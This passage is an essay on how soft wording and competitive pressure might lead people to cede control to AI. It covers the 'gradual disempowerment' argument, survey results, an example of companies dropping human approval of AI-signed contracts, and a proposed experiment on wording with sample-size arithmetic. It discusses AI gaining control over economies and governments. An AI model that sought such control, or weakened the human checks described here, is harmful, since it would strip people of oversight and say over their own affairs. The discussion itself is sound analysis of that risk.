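Insiders may be harder to influence than this suggests, because they know more of the facts. Some also speak plainly. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, of Anthropic's safeguards team, said that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said, but he didn't expect to meet angry people because "we live in a bubble". Lin didn't need a euphemism to keep working, though his candour is little evidence about his colleagues.

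The profession's vocabulary has not reassured all AI researchers either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But many researchers have no say over what the leading companies build, so the survey may not reflect the views of those who do.

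### Ceding control with nobody persuaded

People could also lose control without anyone changing their mind. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they depended on them. Wages make up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Workers can strike, and shoppers can go elsewhere. Even the worst governments of the past needed people to farm, fight and keep records, which limited how badly they could treat everyone.

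AI could remove that need through ordinary competition. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to set prices and book cargo. One requires a manager to approve every contract, while the other lets its system sign them immediately. Customers prefer the faster and cheaper company, so its rival has to drop the approval requirement or shrink. The rival's chief executive may detest the idea of AI rule and still do this to save the company.

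Later steps make the change harder to reverse. If young people expect AI to do a job, they stop training for it, and after some years few people could take the job back. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

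This explanation does not depend on euphemisms, and the Rutgers survey fits the early stages it describes. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Confidence in AI stayed the same, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Many people are evidently adopting AI without having come to trust it. But asking a chatbot to draft a letter is far from ceding control, and people who use AI at work could still refuse to be governed by it.

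Competition also operates within laws. An airline could save money by flying with one pilot instead of two. It doesn't lose business by keeping both, because the law requires its competitors to do the same. A government could similarly make every shipping company keep a human approver. This works less well if foreign companies can take the business, or if the approver signs whatever appears on the screen. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to get such laws changed.

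Wording could matter once competition has created demand for a bill to abolish the approval rule. Legislators who would reject a "Removal of Human Approval Bill" might pass a "Trade Modernisation Bill" without looking closely at it.

Words can also weaken attempts to organise resistance. If people accept what Dean Ball described as a "silent consensus" that AI's rise to power is inevitable, they have little reason to ask for a law that would bind every company, and their belief would help make the prediction come true. A clear name can instead strengthen resistance. Teslo thinks most people sense that a supposed utopia could erode their control, even if they have no formal concept for it, and she credits the term "gradual disempowerment" with giving them one.

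Ceding control may also lead people to use softer words. A company that already lets AI sign its contracts has a reason to call the arrangement a "partnership", so gentle language and AI authority would increase together even if the wording had no effect. Researchers could check which came first, or compare competing companies. If competition explains most of the change, companies whose staff say "takeover" should remove human checks about as fast as those whose staff say "transition".

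### An experiment worth running

Researchers could test the effect of wording by describing one proposal to six groups of people, such as an invented plan to let a company's AI system set the national budget. Two groups would read about a "trusted AI partnership", two would be told plainly that an AI system would set the budget, and two would read about surrender to a "machine god". In each pair, one group would read only that short description. The other would also read a list of facts, identical in all three pairs, including that parliament would have to wait ten years before it could end the arrangement.

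Participants would then say how strongly they supported the proposal, who they thought would run the system, and whether they thought parliament could end the arrangement. The last two questions help separate two effects that earlier studies often mixed. If "partnership" raises support only among people who wrongly assume that parliament can cancel at any time, the word works mainly by leaving facts out. If it also raises support among people who have the facts right, its pleasant tone probably matters too. Including the plain version would show whether the soft word attracts people or the hard one puts them off.

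The groups would have to be fairly large. Researchers measure a standardized difference by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual answers. A standardized difference of 0.2 is conventionally small. On a seven-point scale where answers typically spread by 1.5 points, it would be a gap of 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

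2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

people in each group, or 2,358 in all six. A yes-or-no question would need more. Detecting a rise in support from 50% to 56%, the size of the shift in the invented example, takes about 1,080 people in each group.

Testing whether the facts weaken the effect is even harder. Suppose the soft word has an effect of 0.2 without the facts and 0.1 with them. Researchers would need roughly 3,140 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. In a smaller study, they might find an effect in one pair of groups but not the other, and wrongly conclude that the facts caused the difference.

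A more ambitious study could let some participants hear the opposing slogan, question everyone again a month later, and invite them to write to their representative, to test action as well as opinion. Employees and regulators of AI companies would be the hardest people to recruit. There may be too few of them to fill six large groups, but each could judge several different proposals, some worded softly and others plainly. Researchers could then compare each person's own answers, which takes far fewer people.
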